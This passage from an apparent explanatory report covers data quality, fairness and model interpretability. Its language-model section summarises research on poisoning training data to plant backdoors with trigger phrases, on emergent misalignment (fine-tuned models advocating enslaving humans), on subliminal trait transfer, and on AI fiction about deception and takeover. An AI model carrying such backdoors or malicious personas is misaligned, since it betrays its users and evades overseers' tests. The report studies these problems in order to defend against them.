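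Sambasivan and colleagues blamed faulty data on incentives as well as the physical world. Developers earn recognition for better models and little for careful data collection, which often falls to poorly paid field workers who don't know what the data are for. Many teams also waited until the end to bring in subject experts, such as doctors or farmers.

The hospital algorithm fits this description, although the interviews did not cover it. Its developers chose cost as the label at the start, when it was convenient and looked reasonable. The Society of Actuaries later repeated this mistake in an independent evaluation. It compared the ten most widely used algorithms of this type, including the one Obermeyer and colleagues studied, and judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost.

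### Faults in the objective and in deployment

People often call all of these problems "biased data", but the hospital's cost records may have been accurate, complete and up to date. A developer could have scored well on most of ETSI's metrics and still refused care to sick patients. The fault lay mainly in the objective, meaning what the developer told the model to predict. (Article 10 of the AI Act might still cover such a case, since it judges data by their intended purpose.)

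A poor choice of label is not sharply distinct from faulty data. Cost would have been a better label if Black and white patients had received equal care, so the inequality recorded in the data also contributed. Removing race from the inputs did not help. *The long road to fairer algorithms* (Kusner and Loftus, 2020) recommends drawing a causal diagram before choosing what to predict, showing, for example, that race affects access to care and access affects cost. Drawing the diagram requires expert judgement, because different causal relationships can produce the same data.

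Other harms come from how people use a model. In 2020, police in the United States arrested Christopher Gatlin for an assault he did not commit, after face recognition software matched him to a grainy picture of a hooded, partly hidden face. He spent 17 months in jail. No training set could have made that picture reliable evidence, and the police had nothing to corroborate the match.

The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition to spot suspected shoplifters, mainly in neighbourhoods where most people were not white. Even a program with equal error rates for everyone would have led to more false accusations there, because it scanned more people. The size of the watchlist matters as well. At a rate of one false match in 33,000 comparisons, a shop that compares each customer with 1,000 suspects will wrongly flag about 3% of innocent customers. (The sum assumes that the comparisons are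 independent, and NIST warns that some search programs don't work by making separate comparisons.)

Even the choice of confidence threshold can cause harm. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) found that Amazon's facial recognition software matched 28 members of Congress to mugshots of other people. The ACLU had used the default threshold of 80%, and Amazon replied that it recommends 99% for police work. Amazon's objection was fair, but so was the test, because a buyer in a hurry may never change the default.

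Each kind of fault needs a different fix. Even with a facial recognition program trained on a perfectly balanced set of faces, Rite Aid could still have sent untrained staff to confront customers because of bad photographs.

### Whether more data or larger models would help

Developers often hope that these faults will disappear as datasets and models grow. For random errors this is largely right. Suppose a clinic estimates its patients' average blood pressure from *n* readings, each with random noise of standard deviation σ and a constant error *b*. The expected squared error of the average is

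*b*² + σ²/*n*

If σ is 10 and every cuff reads 5 units too low, the mean squared error of the average is 25 + 1 = 26 with 100 readings and 25.01 with 10,000. More data remove almost all the random error but don't reduce the constant error. Likewise, a million more cost records would improve the hospital algorithm's predictions of cost but not its ability to recognise untreated illness.

When a group is missing from the training data, more data can fix the problem if they come from that group. Face recognition algorithms developed in East Asia tend to do better on East Asian faces than Western ones do, which suggests that the choice of training data matters. If a model has learned a shortcut because X-rays of infected and uninfected patients came from two different sources, adding more X-rays from the same sources would strengthen the false pattern. Adding X-rays of both infected and uninfected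 patients from each hospital would weaken it.

The best evidence for the optimists comes from models trained on very varied data. In 2021, OpenAI's image model CLIP, trained on 400 million captioned pictures from the internet, matched an older network on ordinary photographs and did far better on sketches and unusual views. In 2022, Alex Fang and colleagues attributed the improvement mainly to the variety of the training images, with the dataset's size helping because it made the images more varied.

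Larger models still rely on shortcuts. In 2025, Yu Gu and colleagues gave leading language models medical questions about images and then removed the images. The models answered many of the questions correctly anyway, so a high score on such a test doesn't prove that a model can read a scan.

Face recognition datasets have grown and models have improved for decades, and error rates have roughly halved every two years in NIST's tests. The Federation of American Scientists distinguishes the absolute gap in error rates between groups from the relative gap. If error rates fall from 4% and 2% to 2% and 1%, the absolute gap halves, but one group's error rate is still twice the other's. Among companies that have submitted several versions to NIST since 2018, some have greatly reduced the differences between groups, while others have made no progress or got worse. Better accuracy also encourages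 wider use, so a program that makes fewer mistakes per search may still lead to more wrongful accusations.

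## Language models: what bad training data do and what filtering costs

A hospital could in principle check its patient records one by one, but a language model learns from hundreds of billions of tokens, too many for anyone to read, so its developer has to rely on automatic filters. These filters can miss bad data, and since 2025 researchers have found that quite small amounts of it can change a model's behaviour. They have also found that filters can remove text the model needed.

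The effect of bad data depends partly on the stage of training. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in text taken mostly from the web, and in doing so it learns language, facts and how different kinds of people talk and act. Developers often end pretraining with a shorter phase on higher-quality text, called midtraining. In fine-tuning, they train the model on a much smaller set of examples, typically requests paired with good answers. Samyak Jain and colleagues concluded in 2023 that fine-tuning rarely changes a model's underlying abilities and mostly adds a thin "wrapper" around them. A few thousand examples can therefore change how a model behaves while leaving most of its knowledge intact.

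### How many poisoned documents an attacker needs

An attacker who can add documents to the training data may try to install a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave only when a prompt contains a particular trigger phrase. Ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal the backdoor because they are unlikely to include that phrase.

Earlier studies assumed that the attacker controls a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that would be about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each, which few attackers could plant. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) questioned this assumption. The researchers, from Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests AI models), trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion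 weights. They put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training data to create a backdoor that would make the model produce gibberish.

The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 on models of every size, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for a 600-million-weight model and 0.00016% for a 13-billion-weight model. If the attacker had needed the same share for every model, they would have needed about 5,400 documents for the largest.

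The result also held for other backdoors. One switched an existing model's output from English to German. Another, installed during fine-tuning, made a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse, and increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the dilution.

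Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and a backdoor that made an agent take harmful actions might need more examples. The study didn't test whether the pretraining backdoors would survive the fine-tuning used for real assistants, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. The largest models in the study are much smaller than the leading commercial ones.

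Later work suggests fine-tuning may help, at least against a different attack. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) planted text in public discussions to make models favour one name over another. When one token in a thousand was poisoned, the smallest model, with 65 million weights, chose the favoured name 18.6 percentage points more often than a clean model. After fine-tuning, the difference fell to 7.4 points, about 40% of the original effect. In models with 709 million and 1.3 billion weights, less than 15% of the effect survived. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) found that sensitivity to poisoning depends on a model's size and how far its training has progressed. However, it measured damage to performance on clean text, so it doesn't directly contradict the result on hidden triggers.

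If an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents, an imperfect filter could still be useful. With a filter that catches 90% of them, an attacker who planted 250 would have 25 left, well below the 100 that failed, and would have to plant about 2,500 to get 250 through. But the attacker can write documents to evade the filter. The filter may also discard clean documents, and wrongly discarding one in a thousand would remove 100,000 from a collection of 100 million.

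### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant answering requests for Python code with insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. For instance, it advocated enslaving humans and suggested violence as a way to make quick money. The researchers used the term "emergent misalignment" for bad behaviour in unrelated areas that results from narrow training on bad behaviour.

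Two comparisons helped to rule out simpler explanations. Models trained on secure code didn't show the effect. In the more informative comparison, which *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes, researchers presented the same flawed code as material for a security course, and the broad misalignment largely disappeared.

This result makes it harder to measure data quality with a checklist. A metric that scored only the code would rate both datasets equally, but training on one produced a much more harmful model. The datasets differ in what the request and answer together imply about the assistant. In the security course, the assistant does what the user asked, while in the original dataset it gives the user dangerous code without a warning.

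In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. Like bad code, all of these datasets caused broad misalignment, and subtly wrong advice caused slightly more than absurdly wrong advice. This is worrying because subtle errors are harder for data checks to catch. Broad misalignment also appeared when the team rewarded a reasoning model for giving wrong answers without showing it any examples.

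The team then used a sparse autoencoder to compare GPT-4o's internal activity before and after fine-tuning. They found ten features that strongly controlled the misbehaviour and called the most effective one the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made the original model misbehave, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models behave better. The team proposed that a model learns about many kinds of characters in pretraining, and that fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens the malicious ones. A "bad boy persona" also appeared in some of the reasoning models' chains of thought.

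Later experiments support this account. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* identified a small set of directions in a model's internal activity that existed before fine-tuning. Blocking them throughout fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to the original model raised it to as much as 45.4%. Spreading the same amount of bad data over more subjects made the problem worse. Variety in training data helps keep predictive models from relying on shortcuts, but it can do harm when the data are bad.

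Researchers disagree about why the model changes its general character instead of only learning to write bad code. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) cites a finding by Soligo and colleagues that the broad change is the easier solution for the model to learn. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried different learning schedules to find a better-behaved solution that fitted the narrow training data equally well, but found no strong example. They could also use the model's internal activity before the narrow fine-tuning to partly predict which questions it would later answer badly. Other researchers put more weight on the intent that the data imply or on the training process.

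It is less clear how often this would happen by accident. For *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models on subtly harmful advice written by another language model. Between 17% and 35% of the models' answers to eight open-ended questions were misaligned, compared with less than 1% after fine-tuning on good advice. The team then searched a million web pages for text that activated the features responsible for the misalignment, and found stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those pages did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written based on the pages did.

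Wang and colleagues similarly found that human-written data caused broad misalignment only if the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. The risk may therefore come mainly from the synthetic question-and-answer data that developers now use in large amounts, and less from unpleasant web pages.

The size of the effect also depends on how researchers measure it. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and discrimination. They scored each change as

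(rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

so a rise from 10% to 28% scores 0.2, because it uses up a fifth of the room for the model to get worse. The average change ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relation to size. Part of Ministral's score may reflect lost ability, since it also did worse on general tests. Qwen's immunity may be an artefact, because the training method changed only some of the parts that process text in that model.

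Training on the insecure code produced an average misalignment rate of 0.00 on the eight questions that most earlier studies used, although discrimination rose by 0.18. The learning rate was a tenth of the one Vetter and colleagues used, which may partly explain the weak effect. The study also trained each model only once on each dataset. A developer who asked only those eight questions would still have concluded that the insecure code was harmless.

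Wang and colleagues needed just 200 good examples to fully suppress the misalignment caused by insecure code. But Domingues and colleagues cite work showing that some remedies only hide the problem, so that the model passes the standard tests but still misbehaves when a prompt resembles the bad training data.

### Subliminal learning

An expert can see the flaws in insecure code, but Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model can also pick up a trait from data in which nobody can see it. They told one model, the teacher, that it loved a certain animal, and had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything else, then fine-tuned a second model, the student, on the numbers. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it often named the teacher's. They called this subliminal learning, and reported that misaligned behaviour could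 pass between models in the same way. They didn't find the effect when the two models had different base models.

Two proposed explanations concern individual tokens. The first is that a model's weights link unrelated tokens, so making certain numbers more likely may also make "cat" more likely. For the second, other researchers found that the signal lies where teacher and student would have chosen different numbers, and that the effect disappeared when training ignored those places.

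Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that the effect depends on LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a common shortcut in fine-tuning. LoRA leaves the original weights fixed and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to them. For a 4,000 by 4,000 weight matrix, a rank-8 adapter trains 64,000 numbers instead of 16 million. A higher rank allows more complicated changes.

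With a Qwen model and a teacher model that favored wolves, the student mentioned wolves in 9% of its answers before training, 50% after training at rank 32, and 10% after training at rank 512. When the researchers adjusted all the weights, the effect disappeared. The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. When the researchers removed the prompt used in training, the rate fell from 50% to 13%.

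Nief and colleagues conclude that this is an unstable way to pass on a trait, which seems right, but the effect can still be strong. When they trained and tested the same model under a prompt that called it ChatGPT, it mentioned wolves in up to 98% of answers. Developers also use LoRA widely because it takes little compute, so the effect could do harm even if it is a LoRA artefact. Cloud's most reliable results came from OpenAI's models, whose fine-tuning method OpenAI has not disclosed.

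If the effect occurs in practice, developers cannot rely on filters that judge the data's content to stop it, because the numbers are correctly formatted and have no meaning. They could still check which model produced the numbers. Lineage, one of ETSI's metrics, may therefore matter more than accuracy for synthetic data.

### Filtering out dangerous knowledge

Filters work better when the unwanted material is a specific body of facts. Developers usually train a finished model to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who downloads the weights can typically undo this safeguard with a few hundred steps of fine-tuning. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (*Deep Ignorance*, 2025) instead tried to stop the model from learning the facts.

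They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights, each on 550 billion tokens. The filters targeted biology that serves as a harmless stand-in for knowledge useful in making biological weapons. The stronger filter discarded every document that contained at least two blocklisted terms, which removed 8.4% of the pretraining documents. A more careful version, used in the last stage of training, used a small language model to check whether flagged documents were about the target subject. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

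The filtered models knew much less about the target subject, and this remained true through 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of the relevant biology, more than ten times as much as the best existing safeguards had withstood. The models showed no loss of ability in unrelated areas, such as common sense, reading and general knowledge outside biology.

This is strong evidence that filtering can work with little downside, but the models were small and the tests mostly multiple-choice. A filtered model could still use the dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt, so filtering protects less well when the model can search the web. A safeguard that disrupts the model's processing of such material helped, but no combination of defences withstood both fine-tuning and a prompt that contained the answer.

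The benchmarks also don't capture everything the filter removed. In the last stage of training, the blocklist flagged 9.4% of the documents. The second check cleared nearly half of the flagged documents, which a developer using only the blocklist would have discarded. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that losing so much text may affect models in ways that standard tests don't measure.

### Text about AI itself

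The web also contains a lot of text about AI, much of it about machines that deceive people or seize power. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether models learn to behave as such text describes. They trained four versions of a 6.9-billion-weight model. One learned from ordinary web text, and another from text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two learned from ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic stories and articles, in which AI systems behave badly for one version and well for the other.

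The researchers then described situations to each model, such as having to design its own successor, and offered it a good and a bad course of action. They wrote synthetic documents about the situations in one set of questions, and used another set that the documents didn't cover to test whether the effects carried over.

| Training text | Bad choices, situations covered by the synthetic text | Bad choices, other situations |
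|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Filtering helped, but adding good examples helped much more. The difference lasted through fine-tuning. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Adding the good examples only in midtraining gave most of the benefit, so developers wouldn't have to repeat the expensive part of training.

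Filtering and adding good examples both came with a small loss of general ability. Across seven standard tests, the fine-tuned ordinary model averaged 0.49 and the filtered one 0.48. Models with added good examples averaged 0.45 to 0.47. The one that received these examples throughout training lost the most, and its score on a test of physical common sense fell from 0.66 to 0.55. The team trained each version only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

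Choosing the right answer from two options is also far easier than behaving well during a long task. The bad examples had a surprisingly weak effect, and after fine-tuning, the model trained on them made fewer bad choices than the ordinary model. The good examples didn't protect models from emergent misalignment. The study shows that text about AI affects a model's answers about what an AI would do, but it is weaker evidence about what a more capable model would do.

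### Why some bad text can help

*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) challenges the common practice of removing toxic text before pretraining. In its experiments, models trained on more toxic text produced more toxic output at first, but they also became better at recognising toxicity and represented it more distinctly from other ideas. This made their toxic output easier to reduce afterwards. Too much toxic text, however, may make a model harder to correct.

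In *Deep Ignorance*, by contrast, removing text made models safer. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the results differ because one study concerns technical knowledge and the other concerns behaviour. A model can't state a technical fact it never learned, and such facts come from relatively few documents. Being rude or going along with a harmful request takes no special knowledge, and a model may need to recognise such behaviour to avoid it. In support, they found that models pretrained on text filtered for harmful content in general did not consistently resist tampering better than unfiltered ones.

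The results on text about AI fit this explanation. Many of the good examples described an AI that considered doing something wrong and decided against it, whereas the filtered model's training data contained hardly any such choices. The explanation is still a hypothesis, because nobody has varied the kind of content while keeping the models, filters and tests the same. For now, it supports removing narrow technical knowledge and being much more cautious about removing offensive language.

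### When clean data are not representative

Filtering also harms particular groups of people. To build the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus (C4), a large collection of web text for training language models, Google researchers discarded every page that contained any word from a list of "bad" words. The list included slurs and words such as "sex", and was originally meant to keep embarrassing suggestions out of a search engine's autocomplete.

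In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), Jesse Dodge and colleagues compared C4 with a version made without the blocklist, examining the excluded pages' topics, dialects and mentions of minority groups. They found that the blocklist disproportionately removed text by and about minorities. A single word can't show whether a page is abusive, gives advice on sexual health, or quotes a slur to object to it.

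As with error rates, a small average loss can hide a large loss for one group. Suppose 2% of pages are in a minority dialect, and a filter removes 30% of those but only 5% of the rest. It removes only 5.5% of all pages, but the dialect's share falls from 2% to about 1.5%. Benchmarks in standard English would not reveal the loss either.

Clean data and representative data are different goals because a filter is applied to one document at a time, while representativeness is a property of the whole collection. The goals are compatible when a fault is equally common everywhere, as may be roughly true of garbled or duplicated pages. They conflict when the feature that triggers the filter is more common in some groups' writing or in some subjects. For example, removing text with sexual vocabulary from a medical chatbot's training data would make the data cleaner but the chatbot worse at its job.

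Developers can reduce the conflict by reporting how much a filter removes from each dialect and subject, having a second model read flagged pages in context, and replacing what they remove with similar text. With its more careful filter, *Deep Ignorance* replaced the removed documents with flagged ones that the second model had cleared, which kept the amount of scientific text about the same.

But training data shouldn't match the web's proportions in every respect. A model needs enough text in each dialect to understand its users, but it doesn't need to learn from fiction that AI systems usually betray their makers. The 1% of text about well-behaved AI was deliberately unrepresentative, and it improved the models' choices more than filtering did.

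## Whether an explainable model must be less accurate

Many developers choose opaque models because they believe readable ones make more mistakes. If they are right, legally requiring hospitals to use readable models would harm some patients, as London feared. Whether they are right depends on the data, how readable the model has to be, and how hard the developer has looked for a good readable model.

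### True trade-offs and inefficient choices

Suppose a lender has four models that predict whether applicants will repay a loan.

| Model | Accuracy | Terms a reader must check |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring list | 80% | 5 |
| Additive model | 84% | 12 |
| Decision tree | 83% | 40 |
| Average of many trees | 85% | 20,000 |

The decision tree is an inefficient choice because the additive model is both more accurate and shorter. The other three models form the Pareto frontier, because any gain in accuracy among them requires more terms. The lender faces a trade-off only among these three. For example, replacing the average of many trees with the additive model would lower accuracy by one percentage point.

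The frontier can move when someone invents a better method or searches more thoroughly. On the pneumonia data, for instance, the random forest was off the frontier because a readable additive model was more accurate.

One version of the trade-off is a matter of logic. Every scoring system is also an additive model, as *Interpretable Machine Learning* explains, so the best additive model must fit the training data at least as well as the best scoring system. But developers care about new cases, where a more flexible model may do worse because it has also learned chance patterns in the training data, a problem known as overfitting.

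### Breiman's claim and Rudin's reply

The statistician Leo Breiman made the best-known case for the trade-off in 2001. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, quotes his view that "Simple and interpretable functions do not make the most accurate predictors." Breiman had helped invent CART, a standard method for building decision trees, and he graded trees A+ for interpretability but B for prediction.

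DARPA, the US military's research agency, popularised the idea that explainable models are less accurate with a chart for its explainable AI programme. The chart placed neural networks at the accurate but opaque end and decision trees at the explainable but less accurate end. Rudin objected in 2019 that the chart had no numbers on its axes and did not come from an experiment.

In her later paper, she replies that Breiman compared opaque models with unnecessarily weak simple ones. A linear model has to change its risk estimate by the same amount for each year of age, but the risk of reoffending falls with age and then levels off. An additive model can follow that curve and still fit on a sheet of paper. CART chooses the questions in a tree by rules of thumb, without searching for the best tree overall. That was reasonable on the computers of 1984, but newer programs can find accurate small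 trees within seconds or minutes.

Rudin denies the trade-off only in some cases. She claims that for most tabular data (rows and columns, such as patient records) with noisy outcomes, very simple models do about as well as opaque ones. An outcome is noisy if the inputs don't fully determine it. Whether a borrower repays a loan, for example, may depend on whether they lose their job next year.

She saw this in a project, begun in 2007, to predict fires and explosions in New York's manholes. The data included trouble tickets typed by dispatchers and records of cables dating back to the 1880s. Complex methods did no better than logistic regression, which the power company's engineers could understand. Their comments helped her team fix the dataset and refine the problem, which made the predictions more accurate. Comparing models on a fixed dataset doesn't measure this benefit.

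*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites David Hand's finding that simple models often had more than 90% of the predictive power of much more complex ones on a popular collection of datasets. The remaining difference may still matter a great deal if the model is used to detect cancer.

### Why noise helps simple models

Rudin's explanation starts from an observation that Breiman himself made, that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, define the Rashomon set as all the models in a family *F* whose loss on the training data is within ε of the best:

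R(*F*, ε) = { *f* in *F* : L(*f*) ≤ L(*f\**) + ε }

Here L is the share of training examples that a model gets wrong, and *f\** is the model with the lowest L. If *f\** gets 20% of the examples wrong and ε is one percentage point, the set contains every model that gets at most 21% wrong. A large and varied set may well contain a simple model.

Some arithmetic shows one way in which noise can enlarge the set. Suppose one model is wrong about 5% of cases and a simpler one about 10%. Now flip each label at random with probability ρ. A model with error rate *e* will then appear to be wrong at a rate of

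*e*(1 − ρ) + (1 − *e*)ρ

With ρ = 20%, the two error rates become 23% and 26%. The gap shrinks from five points to three, so if ε is four points, the simpler model is now in the set.

Semenova and colleagues describe a longer path from noise to simplicity, which also involves the analyst's choices:

1. Noise makes a model's loss vary more from one example to the next. In the case above, the variance of the better model's loss rises from 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 to 0.23 × 0.77 = 0.177.
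2. Higher variance makes the training data a worse guide to new cases.
3. The analyst tests the models on held-out data, sees the overfitting and switches to a simpler family.
4. In the simpler family, a larger share of the models are nearly as good as that family's best, so an even simpler model may do as well.

The second step rests on a bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error of every model in the set on new data exceeds its training error by at most

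(2/3*n*) ln(*N*/δ) + √[(2σ²/*n*) ln(*N*/δ)]

where *n* is the number of training examples, *N* the number of models in the set and σ² the largest variance of the loss in the set. With 1,000 examples, a million models and δ = 5%, raising σ² from 0.0475 to 0.177 raises the limit from about 5 percentage points to about 9.

When Semenova and colleagues added noise to four datasets, the best depth for a decision tree fell. When they flipped up to a quarter of the labels in 12 datasets, the number of small trees in the Rashomon set rose on average. They acknowledge that the evidence linking noise to larger Rashomon sets comes mostly from such experiments.

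The weakest step in the argument is the inference from the existence of many good models to the existence of a simple one. Thousands of short decision trees may be nearly as accurate as the best short tree, but even the best one may be much less accurate than a neural network. Rudin therefore adds the condition that simpler functions must be able to approximate the complex ones well. Much of the dispute about the trade-off is over how often this condition holds.

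"Noise" also covers both chance outcomes and wrong labels. If the outcome depends on chance, the smaller gap is real, since no model can predict the chance part. But if clerks entered the wrong labels, the simpler model in the example is still five points worse at predicting the truth, and the test shows a gap of only three points because its labels have the same errors. A hospital with badly kept records could therefore conclude too easily that a simple model is good enough.

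Models in a Rashomon set can also make different decisions about the same person. Two models that are each wrong about 20% of applicants could disagree about up to 40% of them. When models are equally accurate, a lender can choose one that it can explain. But a refused applicant will not learn from the explanation whether an equally accurate model would have approved the loan.

### Tests on tabular data

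*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* is the largest recent comparison of readable models. It tested nine methods for predicting quantities on 137 datasets and seven methods for predicting one of two outcomes on another 79, with several methods in both groups. Explainable boosting machines, a type of additive model, were best at predicting quantities, and linear models were among the worst. The boosting machines were also slightly ahead at predicting one of two outcomes, but most of the other methods were hard to tell apart.

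These results support Rudin's complaint that linear models poorly represent readable models in general. But the study includes no opaque models, so it can't show how much accuracy, if any, a developer loses by avoiding them.

The study did find that the more flexible readable methods needed 10 to 100 times as much computation to train as the simpler ones. A program that searches for the best small tree took about 100 times as long as an ordinary tree-building program. However, each final training run had a limit of five minutes on one processor core, so the extra time is trivial for a hospital that trains a model once a year.

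One result fits the theory about noise less well. On datasets where the task was to predict a quantity, noisier data lowered most methods' scores by similar amounts and did not narrow the gap between simple and flexible methods. This is weak evidence against the theory, because the study's measure of noise also rises when a dataset has too few examples, and because the study tested only readable methods.

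Sven Kruschel and colleagues (2025) compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common alternatives, including opaque models, on 20 tabular datasets. They found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. This is better evidence for Rudin's claim, although an average over 20 datasets can't guarantee the same result on a new one.

Some tabular datasets do show a large gap. *XNNTAB* (Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2025) compares two simple models with XGBoost, an opaque sum of many decision trees, and with the paper's own neural network, which is interpretable by design. The table gives the macro F1 score for five of the paper's seven datasets. This score combines missed cases and false alarms, weights every category equally, and is 1 for a perfect model.

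| What the model predicts | Logistic regression | Decision tree | XNNTab | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a borrower is a good risk | 0.701 | 0.645 | 0.700 | 0.716 |
| Whether income exceeds $50,000 | 0.782 | 0.787 | 0.795 | 0.815 |
| A car's rating | 0.358 | 0.932 | 0.955 | 0.974 |
| Type of forest at a location | 0.476 | 0.844 | 0.878 | 0.942 |
| Phase of a hand gesture | 0.224 | 0.448 | 0.634 | 0.638 |

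The better of the two simple models was within 0.03 of XGBoost on the credit and income datasets, but 0.19 behind on gestures. This is roughly what Rudin would expect, because luck affects people's finances more than it affects the type of a gesture or forest. But the credit and income datasets also have only two possible answers while the others have more, which may explain some of the difference. The comparison omits additive models and optimised trees, so it probably exaggerates how much accuracy simple models lose.

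XNNTab nearly matched XGBoost on gesture data, but it is much harder to read than a short decision tree. It adds up the effects of features that a sparse autoencoder finds in a neural network, and describes each feature with a short rule, such as "unmarried, 22 or younger, and working at most 32 hours a week". That rule covers only 38% of the people who strongly activate the feature. A prediction about forests involves 115 active features on average. Elhadri and colleagues acknowledge that the rules are post-hoc and incomplete.

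### Models with a readable last step

Recent work starts from tabular foundation models. These are large networks that typically learn from huge numbers of artificial tables. Given a new table in which some rows have labels, such a network can predict the missing labels without further training. Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026), in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, replaced the last stage of one of these networks, TabICL, with a weighted average of the labels in the table:

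prediction = *w*₁*y*₁ + *w*₂*y*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*y*ₙ

Each *y* is a past patient's outcome (1 for died, 0 for survived), and each weight *w* depends on the network's measure of how similar that patient is to the new one. The weights add up to 1. A doctor can see which past patients contributed to a prediction and by how much.

On 55 datasets, the best version was right 82.88% of the time and the original network 83.05%. The difference of 0.17 points was not statistically significant, but if it is real, it would mean 1,700 more mistakes per million decisions. TabICL normally averages many runs, which raises its accuracy to 83.33%, so a developer using the best version would give up 0.45 points.

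Reading the explanation is harder, because the version with 82.88% accuracy spread its weights as widely as if it had averaged about 29% of the training rows equally. With 10,000 past patients, the doctor would have about 2,900 cases to look through. When Miftachov and colleagues limited the average to five cases, accuracy fell to 81.28%. This family of models therefore has a trade-off between accuracy and ease of reading, and its size depends on how many cases a person is willing to read.

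*Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum, 2026) gives each new case its own linear rule. The method fits one rule to the whole table, then corrects it using the rows that a foundation model identifies as most similar to the new case. Across 386 evaluations, it was on average 1.1 points less accurate than a leading foundation model, but it beat CatBoost, a widely used opaque method, in 266 of them.

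Both methods leave the foundation model opaque. A loan applicant could see how the points in their rule added up but not why they got that rule. Eisenberg and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't explain how the features affect the choice of similar rows. The explanation could still be useful for safety. If a model gave an asthmatic a low risk of dying from pneumonia and listed five asthmatics who had survived, a doctor might look up their records and find that all five had been in intensive care.

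### Explainability as people experience it

All of these comparisons judge readability by a model's form, such as the number of rules or cases. In a study of two public-policy problems, Andrew Bell and colleagues (2022) instead tested whether people could predict a model's output and identify its most important feature. They also asked participants how well they felt they understood the model.

Bell and colleagues found no direct trade-off between accuracy and explainability, but they also found no advantage for interpretable models. People understood the opaque models, which came with explanations, about as well as the supposedly interpretable ones. The researchers suggested that extra information about a model may confuse people, which fits the apartment experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues.

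The study is a fair challenge to Breiman and Rudin's shared assumption that simple models are easier to understand, but it doesn't show that opaque models are equally safe. Someone who can anticipate a model's output has learned something true about it, but only for the kinds of cases in the test. For example, a person could correctly anticipate hundreds of pneumonia predictions without learning how asthma affects the model's output.

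### Images, speech and language

Rudin accepts that very complex networks perform best on image and language tasks. She attributes this to a lack of noise, since chance plays no part in whether a given photograph contains a chair. This explanation works better for photographs than for language. Even a fluent speaker often can't predict the next word in a sentence, so by her reasoning simple language models should perform well, but they perform poorly.

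Her other condition, that simple functions can approximate complex ones, seems to explain more. A patient's age means something by itself, and a curve can show its effect on risk, but a single pixel, or one of the thousands of measurements in a second of recorded speech, means almost nothing alone. A model has to combine many of them to represent anything like a chair or a word, and a short list of rules about pixels can't do that.

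Researchers have begun to measure how much performance language models lose when their networks are made easy to trace. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on Python code. An ordinary, or dense, transformer uses nearly all its weights, and each neuron has many connections. After every training step, the team set all but the largest weights to zero. The sparsest models kept about one weight in 1,000.

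The team then gave the models 20 simple tasks, such as closing a quotation with the right kind of quotation mark. For each task, a program removed as many of the model's parts as it could without pushing the error above a target. The team called the remaining parts a circuit. At the same level of general ability, circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models.

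The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections. One neuron detects an opening mark, and another distinguishes single marks from double ones. A later part of the network finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text. Removing a circuit while leaving the rest of the model intact badly damaged performance on that circuit's task, which is good evidence that the model used the circuit.

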